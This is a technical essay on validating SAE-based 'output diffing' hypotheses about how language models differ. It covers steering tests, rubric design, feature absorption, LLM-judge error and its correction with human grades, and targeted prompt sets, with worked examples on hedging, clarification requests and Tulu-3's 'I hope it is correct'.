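All the steering experiments above change the model whose activations the SAE decomposes. In output diffing, that model is the reader, which is usually not the target. What a steering test can confirm depends on which model the researcher steers.

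Jiang and colleagues used latents from Llama 3.3 70B to form the hypothesis that Grok-4 asks for more context than its rivals. A researcher could test those latents by adding their directions to Llama's activations. If Llama then asks for more context, and the random and unrelated directions have no such effect, the latents' directions can produce this behaviour in Llama, and their labels become more credible. This result would not explain why Grok-4 asks for context, because Grok-4 has different weights and training, and its developer may have instructed it to ask.

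If steering Llama with the latent does not make it ask for more context, that does not refute the difference the judge counted in the responses. The latent may detect such requests without causing them, or the steering may have been too weak. The judge could have misclassified the responses, but steering Llama wouldn't reveal that.

If the target model is open, researchers can run a better test by training or obtaining an SAE for that model and steering it directly. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this with Llama-3.1-8B, which tends to bring up AI and science when it answers introspective questions. Turning down one latent reduced the share of these answers that used AI and science vocabulary from 97% to 40%. Turning it up increased the share of responses to practical requests that used this vocabulary from 0% to 50–80%, without reducing word variety. This is good evidence that the latent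 affects the behaviour in that model.

A hypothesis from output diffing is about a difference between two models, so showing that a latent causes a behaviour in one of them is not enough. A latent might produce hedging in both model A and model B without being the reason that A hedges more. The researcher would have to show that the latent is more active in A on the same prompts, and that lowering it to B's level reduces the difference in hedging. Suppose, with invented figures, that A hedges in 42% of responses and B in 29%. When the researcher lowers the latent in A to its average level in B, A hedges in 33%. If a random change of the same size to A's activations leaves it at 41%, the latent accounts for about 8 of the 13 points. This test is most practical when A is a finetuned version of B, since one SAE can then often work for both.

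Outsiders can do none of this with a closed model such as GPT-5. They can change the prompt, or add instructions as Yan and colleagues did in Diplomacy, but these interventions act on the input and do not single out a latent. If only steering could confirm a hypothesis, nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that GPT-5 uses more tables than another model, even though a short program can count them. Demanding an intervention is therefore reasonable only when someone claims to know why a model behaves as it does.

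## Whether a grading rubric measures what the latent detected

In all the tests so far, either a judge applies a written description to the compared responses or to steered ones, or a reader uses it to guess which model wrote a text. These tests evaluate the description, and they also evaluate the SAE's finding only if the description fits the same responses that activate the latent. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that scoring a latent through a written explanation makes it difficult to separate the explanation's quality from the latent's.

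A rubric can be broader than the latent. Suppose a latent is active when a model asks for clarification, and a researcher writes a rubric for "caution". If model A refuses more requests than model B, the judge may well rate A as more cautious, even if A asks for clarification no more often than B. That rating would be correct, but it would not confirm the difference the latent detected.

A rubric can also be narrower than the latent. Suppose A does ask for clarification more often, but mostly with phrases such as "tell me more about your setup". A rubric that counts only sentences with a question mark might show no difference, and the researcher would reject a correct hypothesis.

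A broad rubric may not matter to someone who only wants to know how A behaves, since the difference is real whichever method found it. It matters more when researchers compare methods, because they then credit the SAE for a lucky description. A narrow rubric is a problem for both purposes.

### From a label to a rubric

The first step is to read texts that do and don't activate the latent. Jiang and colleagues label a latent by comparing its activating texts with random other texts, but the two groups are often too easy to tell apart. A recipe, for example, differs from a request for clarification in dozens of ways. Texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent narrow the description down much faster. To find some, a researcher can search the non-activating responses for words that are common in the activating ones. If the latent is active on "let me know which version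 you have" but not on "let me know how it goes", it does not simply detect the phrase "let me know".

The researcher then states one property that a grader can observe in a response. Some published hypotheses don't do this. One from the clustering baseline describes LLaVA-Next's responses as either more complete or less helpful and more incomplete. Another, from the summarising baseline, covers both trying to fulfil problematic requests and refusing on ethical grounds. Both passed the 1-point threshold, at +1.5 and +1.1 points, although neither result shows what LLaVA-Next does more often. The SAE pipeline produced a milder case, a hypothesis that combines disclaimers with verbal signs of uncertainty.

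A rubric must omit model names, which could sway the grader, and words about a model's internals or intentions, which the grader can't observe. For example, one of Goodfire's labels is "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop". A grader can check whether a response repeats the same sentence three times, but not whether the model is stuck.

Rewording can also move the description away from what the latent detects. In a study of successive OpenAI models, Jiang and colleagues selected a latent labelled "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena". They relabelled it as giving agency to inanimate settings and objects, and had a judge look for personification. "Rain swept across the valley" fits the old label better than the new one, while "the clock refused to forgive him" fits only the new one. The new label may be more accurate, but finding out requires comparing both labels with the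 latent's activity.

The next part of the rubric is a set of rules for what to include and exclude, with borderline examples. For requests for clarification, a useful example is Grok-4's response to the egg riddle, which answers under several readings and asks for more context only if none of them fits. Graders could reasonably disagree about whether it counts unless the rubric specifies this.

The rubric must also specify what the grader is judging and what to answer when unsure. In the SAE pipeline, a latent counts as active in a response if it activates on at least one token. Under a matching rubric, the grader therefore checks whether the property occurs at least once in the response, not whether the response is cautious overall.

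Finally, the researcher tests the rubric on responses that weren't used to write it, some that activate the latent and some that don't.

### What the published judge prompt leaves open

The judge prompt that Jiang and colleagues published is a good example. It requires the judge to give reasons, to answer no when unsure, and to describe, for any response that narrowly fails, a version that would have passed. A person who reads these descriptions can work out where the judge sets the threshold for passing.

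The prompt is the same for every hypothesis, so the judge has to decide any detail the hypothesis leaves out. The judge must consider both explicit and implicit signs of the property. "This might be a strain" is an explicit hedge, but it is unclear whether a response that lists three possible injuries hedges implicitly. The judge must also decide whether the response "clearly embodies" the property, which could exclude a long answer with a single hedge, even though that hedge would activate the latent.

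Another instruction is to ignore anything in the hypothesis about an "assistant" or "user". This makes sense when a label mentions an assistant only in passing, but in a hypothesis about asking the user for context, the user is part of the property. A judge that followed the instruction literally might count a short story in which a detective asks a witness for details as a match.

The wording of a rubric can change what the judge counts. For a different task in the same paper, checking correlations between latents, Jiang and colleagues had the judge count a property as present if the text had it or was merely related to the concept. Under that rule, the judge could mark hedging as present in an essay about hedging in academic prose, even if the essay contained no hedges.

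### Four rubrics for "more cautious"

In their blog post, Nick and Lily described Grok 4 as more careful than other frontier models to state its assumptions and explore nuanced interpretations. The later paper narrowed this claim to clarifying ambiguities. GPT-5 came closest to Grok 4 in requests for context, but a version of Qwen3 came closest in disclaimers, so the second most cautious model depends on the kind of caution. None of the four SAE hypotheses about Grok 4 is mainly about refusing, which many people would consider the most cautious response.

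The following rubrics split caution into four properties. For each property, the grader reads the whole response, answers yes if the property appears at least once, and answers no when unsure.

| Property | Yes | No | Borderline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Declines to do all or part of what the user asked | Does it, but adds a warning | Declines to give a dose but explains how the drug works: yes |
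| Hedging | Presents a claim of its own as uncertain | Reports someone else's doubts, or uses "may" to give permission | "Most dogs like carrots": no, because it limits the claim without doubting it |
| Adding a disclaimer | Advises the user to consult a professional, or states that the answer is no substitute for expert advice | Warns about the subject itself, as in "bleach burns skin" | "I can't examine you, so treat this as general information": yes |
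| Asking for clarification | Asks for information needed to interpret or answer the request | Offers more help, or asks whether the answer was useful | Answers under several readings, then asks for context if none fits: yes |

The disclaimer rubric follows a definition that Jiang and colleagues used in a search task. Their hypothesis about Grok-4's disclaimers also covers remarks that a response's ideas are subjective, which this rubric would exclude. So even "disclaimer" can mean two different properties in one paper.

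A single response can satisfy several rubrics, so it needs a separate grade for each. Suppose a researcher has a latent labelled "caution" and applies all four rubrics to 50 random responses that activate it and 50 that don't. The table gives invented counts of yes answers.

| Rubric | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 3 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Hedging | 31 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
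| Adding a disclaimer | 9 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Asking for clarification | 43 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

This latent tracks requests for clarification. Most of the responses that activate it also contain hedges, but hedges are almost as common in the other responses. Someone who read only the activating responses might have called it a hedging latent, and we would learn little about what it detected by testing with the hedging rubric.

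The 5 requests among the inactive responses matter more than they seem to. If the latent is active in 10% of all responses, then out of 1,000 responses there are 100 active ones, of which about 86 ask for clarification, and 900 inactive ones, of which about 90 do. The latent is therefore active on only about 49% of the responses that ask for clarification. (Five out of 50 is a rough estimate, so a real check would need more inactive responses.)

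### How closely latents match their labels

Jiang and colleagues measured this match with the F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of responses activating the latent that fit the label. Recall is the share of responses fitting the label that activate the latent. (Movva and colleagues used the two terms the other way round in their guarantee about labels, because they treated the description as the prediction.) The score is

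F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the clarification latent above, precision is 86% and recall is 49%, which gives an F1 of 0.62.

The study used 1,000 texts from each of three sources: the Pile (a large mixed collection of text), abstracts of biology papers, and GPT-5's responses to chat prompts. The researchers sampled 100 latents that were active in more than 10% of the texts. They treated Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments of whether each text fitted each latent's label as the truth. They did this for the SAE they had used for output diffing, whose reader is Llama 3.3 70B, and for a similar one based on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

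With new labels written for each source, the larger reader had a clearly higher median F1 on GPT-5's responses, but the two readers scored about the same on the other two sources. This is encouraging for output diffing, since chatbot responses resemble the conversations Goodfire used to train the SAE. With Goodfire's original labels, the larger reader's scores were similar across all three sources. Jiang and colleagues conclude that improving F1 further will probably take more fundamental changes to SAEs than a bigger reader.

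F1 scores tend to be higher for common properties. If half of all texts have a property and a latent is active in a random half, precision and recall are both 50%, so F1 is 0.5. If both shares are one tenth, F1 is 0.1. The study left out latents active in 10% of texts or fewer, so its results may give too favourable a picture of rarer latents.

A good F1 does not guarantee that the difference between two models is real, either. Take the hedging latent from the worked example in the first section, which was active in 420 of A's 1,000 responses and 290 of B's. Suppose its precision is 90% for both models, but its recall is 90% for A and only 62% for B. The number of responses that fit the label is the number of active responses times precision, divided by recall. That is about 420 for each model, so the models hedge about equally often. Yet the latent shows a difference of 13 points, and its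 F1 over all 2,000 responses is 0.82. In output diffing, precision and recall are therefore worth checking separately for each model.

Labels that sound right can also mislead. In their search task, Jiang and colleagues ranked 10,000 chatbot responses by the activity of latents whose labels matched a description. For responses that put questions to the user, the best-matching label was "The assistant soliciting user opinion or input through questions". Someone testing whether a model asks more questions would have had good reason to trust that label, but the ranking's average precision was only 0.159, where 1 means that every matching response ranks above all the others. A search that compared the responses with example phrases from a language model scored 0.499. The SAE ranking combined several latents, so the one with that label may not be the cause of the poor score. The SAE also did better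 than the other method on chatbot responses overall, and this was one of the three descriptions on which it fell furthest behind.

### When a latent stays inactive

Even if every text that activates a latent fits its label, many other texts that fit the label may not activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens, without using labels. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short excerpts that activated the latent and had the model write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

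Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs of about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for SAEs of about a million latents. Some latents that seemed easy to interpret still had low sensitivity. In one of the larger SAEs, 82 of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those were at 0.2 or less.

Poor imitation by GPT-4.1-mini does not seem to explain the failures. Human raters compared 62 of the new texts that had not activated the latent with excerpts that had. They rated 79% of the new texts indistinguishable from the excerpts. The figure for genuine activating texts was 83%.

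These averages are probably too high for latents in general. Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that often stopped activating when they shortened the text. That removed 51% of the latents in the 65,000-latent SAEs and 79% in the largest. Latents that depend on a longer context, as a clarification latent might, were more likely to be removed.

In an early version of the method, the new texts activated the latent less often when the researchers added an automatically written description of it to the instructions. They think this happened because some descriptions were too general and imprecise. A rubric based on such a description would measure something broader than what the latent detected.

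Max-pooling makes up for some of the missed cases. If a latent activates on each hedge independently with a 50% chance, it has an 87.5% chance of activating at least once in a response with three hedges. But the misses may not be independent, because a latent can be inactive on a whole class of cases.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced one cause of this, which they named feature absorption. They found a latent in a Gemma 2 2B SAE that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", but a latent for that word was active. Removing the narrower latent's contribution greatly weakened the model's ability to identify the first letter, so that latent carried information about the letter as well as the word.

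The sparsity penalty can lead a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to fold one feature into the latent for another. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" always involves both. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction needs both latents active at a value of 1, so the penalty is proportional to 2. If the latent for "short" instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the same vector alone with a value of √2, or about 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the vector perfectly, so training favours the second because its penalty is lower.

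Chanin and colleagues confirmed feature absorption in a small simulation with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped activating when both were present. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

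Absorption is harder to notice than feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a general one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numbers that no longer activates on dates or percentages because these have their own latents. Its activating texts would still contain numbers, so "contains a number" would look like a good rubric even though it is too broad.

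Researchers can measure absorption when they know the general property in advance. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes an absorption score among its eight tests for SAEs. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the score with ten words that start with S. If narrower latents fire instead of the general latent on three of them, the absorption rate is 30%.

For output diffing, a researcher can check which other latents are active on responses that fit the rubric but leave the original latent inactive. In the hedging example, the latent was inactive on about 42 of A's hedged responses and 159 of B's. If a narrower latent for medical hedges is active on all of these responses and no others, counting a response as hedged when either latent is active shrinks the difference between the models from 13 points to a little over 1. The pipeline alone would probably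 have missed this, because it keeps only latents that are more frequent in A's responses, and the medical latent may well be more frequent in B's.

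## How grading errors change the measured difference

A rubric that matches its latent exactly still gives the right difference between two models only if the grader applies it correctly. The main SAE studies use language models as graders because people can't read thousands of responses for every hypothesis. Whether a language model can replace human graders depends partly on how many mistakes it makes, but more on whether it makes the same mistakes for both models.

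### Equal errors shrink a difference

A yes-or-no grader's sensitivity, s, is how often it marks yes when a response has the property. Its specificity, c, is how often it marks no when a response lacks the property, so its false-positive rate is 1 − c. A response counts as having the property if human graders say it does.

If a share θ of a model's responses have the property, the judge correctly marks sθ of all responses yes and wrongly marks another (1 − c)(1 − θ) yes. The rate it reports is

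p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Suppose A hedges in 30% of responses and B in 20%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The judge will flag 31% of A's responses as hedging (24% correctly and 7% falsely) and 24% of B's (16% correctly and 8% falsely). The measured difference is therefore 7 points, while the true difference is 10.

If s and c are the same for both models, subtracting one rate from the other gives

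p_A − p_B = (s + c − 1)(θ_A − θ_B)

The factor s + c − 1 is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the truth. If the index is positive, and sensitivity and specificity are each the same for both models, grading errors can't create or reverse a difference, but they can hide a small one. With an index of 0.7, a true difference has to exceed about 1.4 points to pass a 1-point threshold. If sensitivity and specificity differ between the models, grading errors can create a difference even when the index is the same for both. For example, if sensitivity and specificity are 0.8 and 0.9 for one model but 0.9 and 0.8 for the other, the index is 0.7 for both, but a true rate of 20% in both is measured as 24% and 34%.

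Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this index. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that a judge that accepts most answers can look accurate when most answers are correct, even if it barely tells good answers from bad ones. Similarly, when a behaviour is rare, such as a refusal that appears in 5% of responses, a judge that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but has an index of zero.

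### Unequal errors can create one

Suppose models A and B both hedge in 20% of responses and the judge's sensitivity is 0.8 for both, but its false-positive rate is 5% for A and 12% for B. The judge labels 16% + 4% = 20% of A's responses as hedging and 16% + 9.6% = 25.6% of B's, a 5.6-point difference caused entirely by its higher false-positive rate for B.

Collecting more responses only makes this error look more statistically significant. With 1,000 responses per model, 5.6 points is about three standard errors, and with 10,000 it is more than nine. New prompts don't help either, because the judge will make the same mistakes on them.

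When two models have the same true rate θ, the false difference is

θ × (gap in sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (gap in false-positive rate)

When a property is uncommon, false positives affect the measured difference more than missed cases do. At a true rate of 20%, a 7-point gap in false-positive rates adds 5.6 points to the measured difference, while a 7-point gap in sensitivity adds 1.4.

Comparing ten models can also hide a real difference, because Jiang and colleagues subtract the highest rate among the nine rivals from the target's rate. Suppose the target hedges in 30% of responses and each rival in 20%, and the judge detects 80% of the hedged responses from every model. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of every model's unhedged responses, the measured lead is 7.5 points. If that false-positive rate is 12% for just one rival, the measured lead falls to 1.9 points.

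Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where unequal grading errors reversed a comparison between two models. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 (Youden's index 0.09 and 0.18) than for Qwen (0.38 and 0.53).

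Deciding whether a biology answer is right is probably harder than deciding whether a response contains a table, so these figures are more a warning than an estimate for output diffing. Fiedler also cites a 2025 benchmark by Tan and colleagues on which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would shrink a true difference of 10 percentage points to a measured difference of 6.

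The formula for the false difference also limits what grading errors can explain. If Grok-4 and GPT-5 actually offered further help equally often, the judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate would have to differ by at least 46 points between them to produce Grok-4's 46-point lead. A gap that large is hard to believe for something as concrete as a closing offer. But a gap of little more than a point in false-positive rates would be enough to produce Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.2-point lead in sarcastic agreement.

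### Why a judge's errors differ between models

Response length can affect the error rate when the rubric asks whether a property occurs at least once. Suppose the judge wrongly detects a hedge in 2% of 100-token passages that contain none. It will wrongly flag about 4% of hedge-free responses that are 200 tokens long and 15% of those that are 800 tokens long. If one model writes 200-token responses, the other writes 800-token responses, and 20% of each model's responses contain a hedge, these false positives alone produce a measured difference of almost 9 points. Length can also lower the measured rate if the judge misses a single hedge in a long response. Either effect could matter for the finetuned Qwen model, whose responses were about a seventh as long as the original's.

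Formatting mostly affects the judge's sensitivity. A judge will easily find a warning under a bold heading but may miss the same warning in the middle of a paragraph, so a model that uses headings may seem more cautious. The judge's instructions can strengthen this effect. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, one of the judge's tie-breaking rules is to prefer explicit signals over implicit ones.

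A judge may also give higher scores to models from its own developer, or be better at recognising habits it shares with them. Kempf and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so any favouritism should largely cancel out in the measured difference. It would not cancel out in Jiang and colleagues' comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine models from other developers, which used the same judge.

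Fiedler's results are some evidence that a judge's being from the same family as the model it grades is not always the main problem. In biology, Gemma 3 trailed by almost as much when Gemma 4 graded the answers as when Mistral Large did. Whatever made Gemma 3's answers hard to grade affected judges from two developers.

When a judge compares two responses, their order can also affect its verdict. Kempf and colleagues swapped the order at random half the time, which protects the measured difference between the models but not the other measures they report. Suppose that, out of 500 pairs, a property favours model A in 100 and neither model in 400. An unbiased judge would give a frequency of 20% and an accuracy of 100%. If the judge instead picks whichever response comes first in 100 of the undecided pairs, about 50 of those verdicts go to each model. Frequency rises to 40% and accuracy falls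 to 75%, while the difference stays at 20 points. VibeCheck avoids this by showing every pair in both orders, which requires twice as many judgements.

### One response or two, one judge or several

Grading responses one at a time gives each model its own rate, and researchers can reuse these grades when they add another model. Ten models need ten sets of grades, whereas comparing every pair would take 45 sets of comparisons. But the judge has to apply the same threshold to every response, and if it doesn't, a borderline response may pass or fail by chance.

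Grading responses in pairs makes small differences of degree easier to notice, such as five hedges versus two. But it doesn't show how common the property is, and a response with one hedge may look confident beside a response with five. Fiedler points out that paired grading and single grading both need human grades to correct the judge's errors. For output diffing, single grading fits hypotheses about whether something occurs, while paired grading fits hypotheses about tone or length.

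Using several judges helps if their mistakes are independent. If three such judges each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, their majority vote has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, which raises Youden's index from 0.70 to 0.87. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than one judge.

Agreement between judges does not rule out an error they all share. Yan and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Their three judges had a kappa of 0.04 when guessing which excerpt came from which stage of training, and 0.61 once they had a hypothesis to apply. The increase shows that the judges applied the hypothesis in similar ways, but they would also agree if they all mistook long answers for cautious ones.

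### What the SAE studies checked

Jiang and colleagues mention no comparison with human graders when they describe their judge or the differences it confirmed. They told the judge to answer no when unsure, which offers some protection because it should lower the false-positive rate, though it should also lower sensitivity. Suppose sensitivity falls to 0.6 and the false-positive rates fall to 1% for one model and 2% for the other. If both models have a true rate of 20%, the false difference is only 0.8 points, but a real difference of 10 points would shrink to about 6.

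Kempf and colleagues write that checking by human experts would be ideal but does not scale, and that manual verification remains essential for important hypotheses. They instead used simple programs to check for tables and equations and to measure response length. A program is better than any judge for these kinds of properties because it makes few errors, and those errors are the same for both models. No such program exists for caution, sarcasm or harmful advice.

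Yan and colleagues came closest to comparing judges with people, by having both try to put excerpts in training order. But the task tested how well each could use a hypothesis, so it doesn't give the judges' sensitivity or specificity.

### Correcting the count with human grades

The usual remedy is to have people grade a random sample of responses and use it to correct the judge's count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It solves the formula for the reported rate to recover the true one:

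θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the first example, the judge's 31% becomes (0.31 − 0.1)/0.7 = 30%, and its 24% becomes 20%. The estimates of s and c come from the human grades.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the human-graded responses differ in kind from the rest, if the judge's error rates depend only on whether the property is present. This suggests measuring those rates once and reusing them for every model. Fiedler objects that the rates may also depend on the model.

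In the second example, the false-positive rates of 5% and 12% average 8.5%. Using this average for both models gives corrected rates of 16.1% and 23.9%. The false difference grows from 5.6 to 7.8 points because the correction divides by Youden's index, which is less than 1 here. Using each model's own error rates gives 20% for both.

The same thing happened in Fiedler's data. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points.

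| Subject and method | True lead | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, raw verdicts | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Biology, shared error rates | +4.8 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Biology, separate error rates | +4.8 | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Biology, PPI++ | +4.8 | +14.9 | +13.7 |
| Maths, raw verdicts | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Maths, shared error rates | +0.3 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Maths, separate error rates | +0.3 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
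| Maths, PPI++ | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

Separate error rates removed most of the bias, but in biology the interval for the Mistral judge ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ was the most dependable method overall, though it overstated the lead in biology. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) also compared PPI++ with the Rogan–Gladen correction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and, by Fiedler's account, found PPI++ more efficient.

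PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human grades and uses the judge to make them more precise. For each model,

corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate on the sample)

The weight λ is larger when the judge agrees closely with people. With λ = 1, the second example might look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
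|---|---|---|
| People, 200 responses | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Judge, the same 200 | 20.0% | 25.5% |
| Judge, 1,000 others | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| Corrected rate | 20.0% | 20.1% |

The judge grades B too highly in both sets of responses, so this error cancels out. The gain in precision is modest. With the best choice of λ, the standard error of the difference falls from 4.0 points with human grades alone to about 3.1. People would need to grade about 330 responses from each model to match that without the judge. Running the judge on millions more responses would not remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 200 human grades.

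### A practical procedure

A researcher can apply this to output diffing by giving both models the same random sample of prompts and having two people grade every response. The researcher should remove model names and phrases such as "As Grok, I", shuffle the responses, and hide the judge's verdicts from the graders. Graders may still recognise a model by a distinctive style, but they can't use names to identify the model they expect to be cautious.

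The two people should grade independently, using the judge's rubric, and the researcher should report their agreement for each model. Percentage agreement can mislead when a property is rare. Suppose each person marks 11 of 200 responses yes, but only 2 of these are the same. They agree on 182 responses, or 91%, yet chance alone would give about 90%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance like Fleiss' kappa but is for two graders, is only 0.13. With agreement this low, the researcher should improve the rubric before concluding that the judge is at fault. If agreement is good, the graders can settle their remaining disagreements by a rule fixed in advance.

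The researcher then compares the judge's grades with the settled human grades and reports sensitivity, specificity and Youden's index for each model separately, with intervals. The corrected difference should be calculated from each model's own human-graded sample. Its interval should account for uncertainty in both the human sample and the judge's count, and for the pairing of the two responses to each prompt.

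If the index is low for either model, or clearly differs between them, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result. When a hypothesis involves a difference of only a few points, it may be better to have people grade more responses and not use the judge.

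## Whether the difference appears on new prompts written to test it

Even with perfect grading, the measured difference between two models depends on the mix of prompts. When Dunlap compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on a fixed list of traits, the models differed less in humour and emotional tone on technical prompts than on writing prompts, but more in logical rigour. Suppose model A jokes more often than model B by 20 points on writing prompts and by 2 points on technical ones. A sample with 80% writing prompts and 20% technical prompts gives an overall difference of 16.4 points, while reversing those proportions gives 5.6.

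Held-out prompts from the same source don't solve this, because they have the same mix. To find out where a difference occurs, a researcher has to write prompts for the purpose, as Jiang and colleagues did for two hypotheses.

### Do newer OpenAI models personify objects more?

Jiang and colleagues collected responses to 1,000 chat prompts from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. To find habits that depend on the kind of prompt, they looked for pairs of latents, one active in the prompt and one in the response. They measured how strongly the two go together by normalised pointwise mutual information:

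NPMI = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / (−ln p(x, y))

Here p(x) is the share of prompts that activate the first latent, p(y) is the share of responses that activate the second, and p(x, y) is the share of exchanges with both. NPMI is 0 if the latents are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together.

The researchers kept pairs of prompt and response latents whose normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) rose with every new model. Further filters left about 70 pairs, from which they chose one "largely out of interest". Its prompt latent was about staying in character during role-play, and its response latent, once relabelled, was about personifying objects and settings.

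This was a weak basis for a claim about the models. Even if a pair has no trend, its five values will be in rising order one time in 120, and the search covered a great many pairs. A latent could also qualify while active in only a little over 1% of texts, perhaps a dozen prompts.

NPMI can also rise without personification becoming more common in role-play. Suppose 5% of prompts ask for role-play, and 3% of all exchanges combine role-play with personification. If an older model personifies objects in 12% of all its responses, the NPMI is 0.46. If a newer model does so in only 5%, the NPMI is 0.71. Both models personify objects in 60% of their role-play responses, but the newer one does so less often elsewhere.

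GPT-4o wrote 185 new role-play prompts, all five models answered them, and a judge checked each response for personification. The rate rose over the generations, and GPT-5 personified objects almost every time. This rules out the explanation that only the NPMI had changed, because the judge counted personification within role-play. The rise is also unlikely to be an accident of a few prompts. With 185 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two models' rates is at most about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a substantial rise from chance.

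The test did not include creative prompts without role-play, so newer models may personify objects more in any kind of fiction. Length could also contribute, since a longer story has more room for personification.

The prompts may have encouraged the behaviour. GPT-4o's instructions were to encourage "creative character embodiment and immersive storytelling", with fantastical situations among the suggested themes. Every model received the same prompts, so their wording alone doesn't explain the trend. But if newer models are better at following a request for immersive writing, the test may have measured that ability. Adding plain role-play prompts, such as "Act as a job interviewer", would help to show whether the trend depends on asking for immersive writing.

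### When does Tulu-3 write "I hope it is correct"?

The other test began with a model's training data, which few developers publish. *TÜLU 3* (2024) describes a family of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with their data, code and training recipes. Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 examples from the supervised finetuning data, from which the model learns to imitate sample responses.

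Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts correlated with latents for hope in the responses. The researchers read the examples and found that responses to some mathematics prompts contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". Their LLM baseline had missed this correlation. The sentence comes from a formatting instruction for the model that generated the examples, and it is unclear whether the developers wanted Tulu-3 to learn it.

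A correlation in the training data doesn't establish that the model has the habit. *TÜLU 3* also uses preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, either of which could weaken the habit. It is also hard to tell from the data what triggers the sentence, because mathematics, lists and characters tend to occur together in these prompts.

The researchers generated new problems that varied these features separately. A problem could have two or three numbered parts, a single part, or a single part with its information set out as a list. It could have a named character, an unnamed character or none. This gave nine combinations for each type of question, including mathematics and coding. The single-part problem with a list is a control that lets researchers tell whether the model responds to list formatting or to having several questions to answer.

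Tulu-3 wrote the sentence on the new prompts, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model from the same base, never did. Tulu-3 also wrote it for coding problems with several parts and a character, but less often for single-part problems without a character.

These results rule out the possibilities that the sentence was in the data but had no effect on the model, that every chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B shares the habit, and that the habit is confined to mathematics. They don't strictly prove that these particular examples caused the habit, because Tulu-3 and Meta's model differ in all their training after the base model. Still, the wording is so specific that another source is hard to believe. Retraining Tulu-3 with the sentence deleted from the data would test this directly. A text search can count the sentence in outputs without a judge.

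### A test that "model A is more cautious" could fail

The hypothesis "model A is more cautious than model B" is too vague to test as it stands. The researcher first has to choose one kind of caution, such as hedging, and a rubric for it. They also have to specify the direction and minimum size of the difference they expect, and write two sets of prompts, one where the difference should appear and one where it should not.

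| Prompts | Example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, where the answer depends on missing facts or experts disagree | "My knee clicks when I climb stairs. Why?" | A hedges more often than B, by at least 5 points |
| Settled questions | "How many sides does a hexagon have?" | The difference is below 5 points |

Settled questions help the researcher tell caution from a verbal habit. Suppose A hedges in 31% of responses to open questions and B in 20%. If the rates on settled questions are 4% and 3%, A's extra hedges occur mostly where there is something to be uncertain about. If they are 14% and 3%, A hedges more on both kinds of question, and it would be wrong to call it cautious. The researcher should test directly whether the gap between A and B differs between open and settled questions. It isn't enough to find that one gap is statistically significant and the other isn't, since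 that can happen when the gaps are almost equal.

The researcher should write down in advance what would refute the prediction. A reasonable rule is that the prediction fails if the 95% interval for the difference on open questions lies entirely below 5 points, and succeeds if the interval lies entirely above 5. If the interval includes 5, the result is inconclusive.

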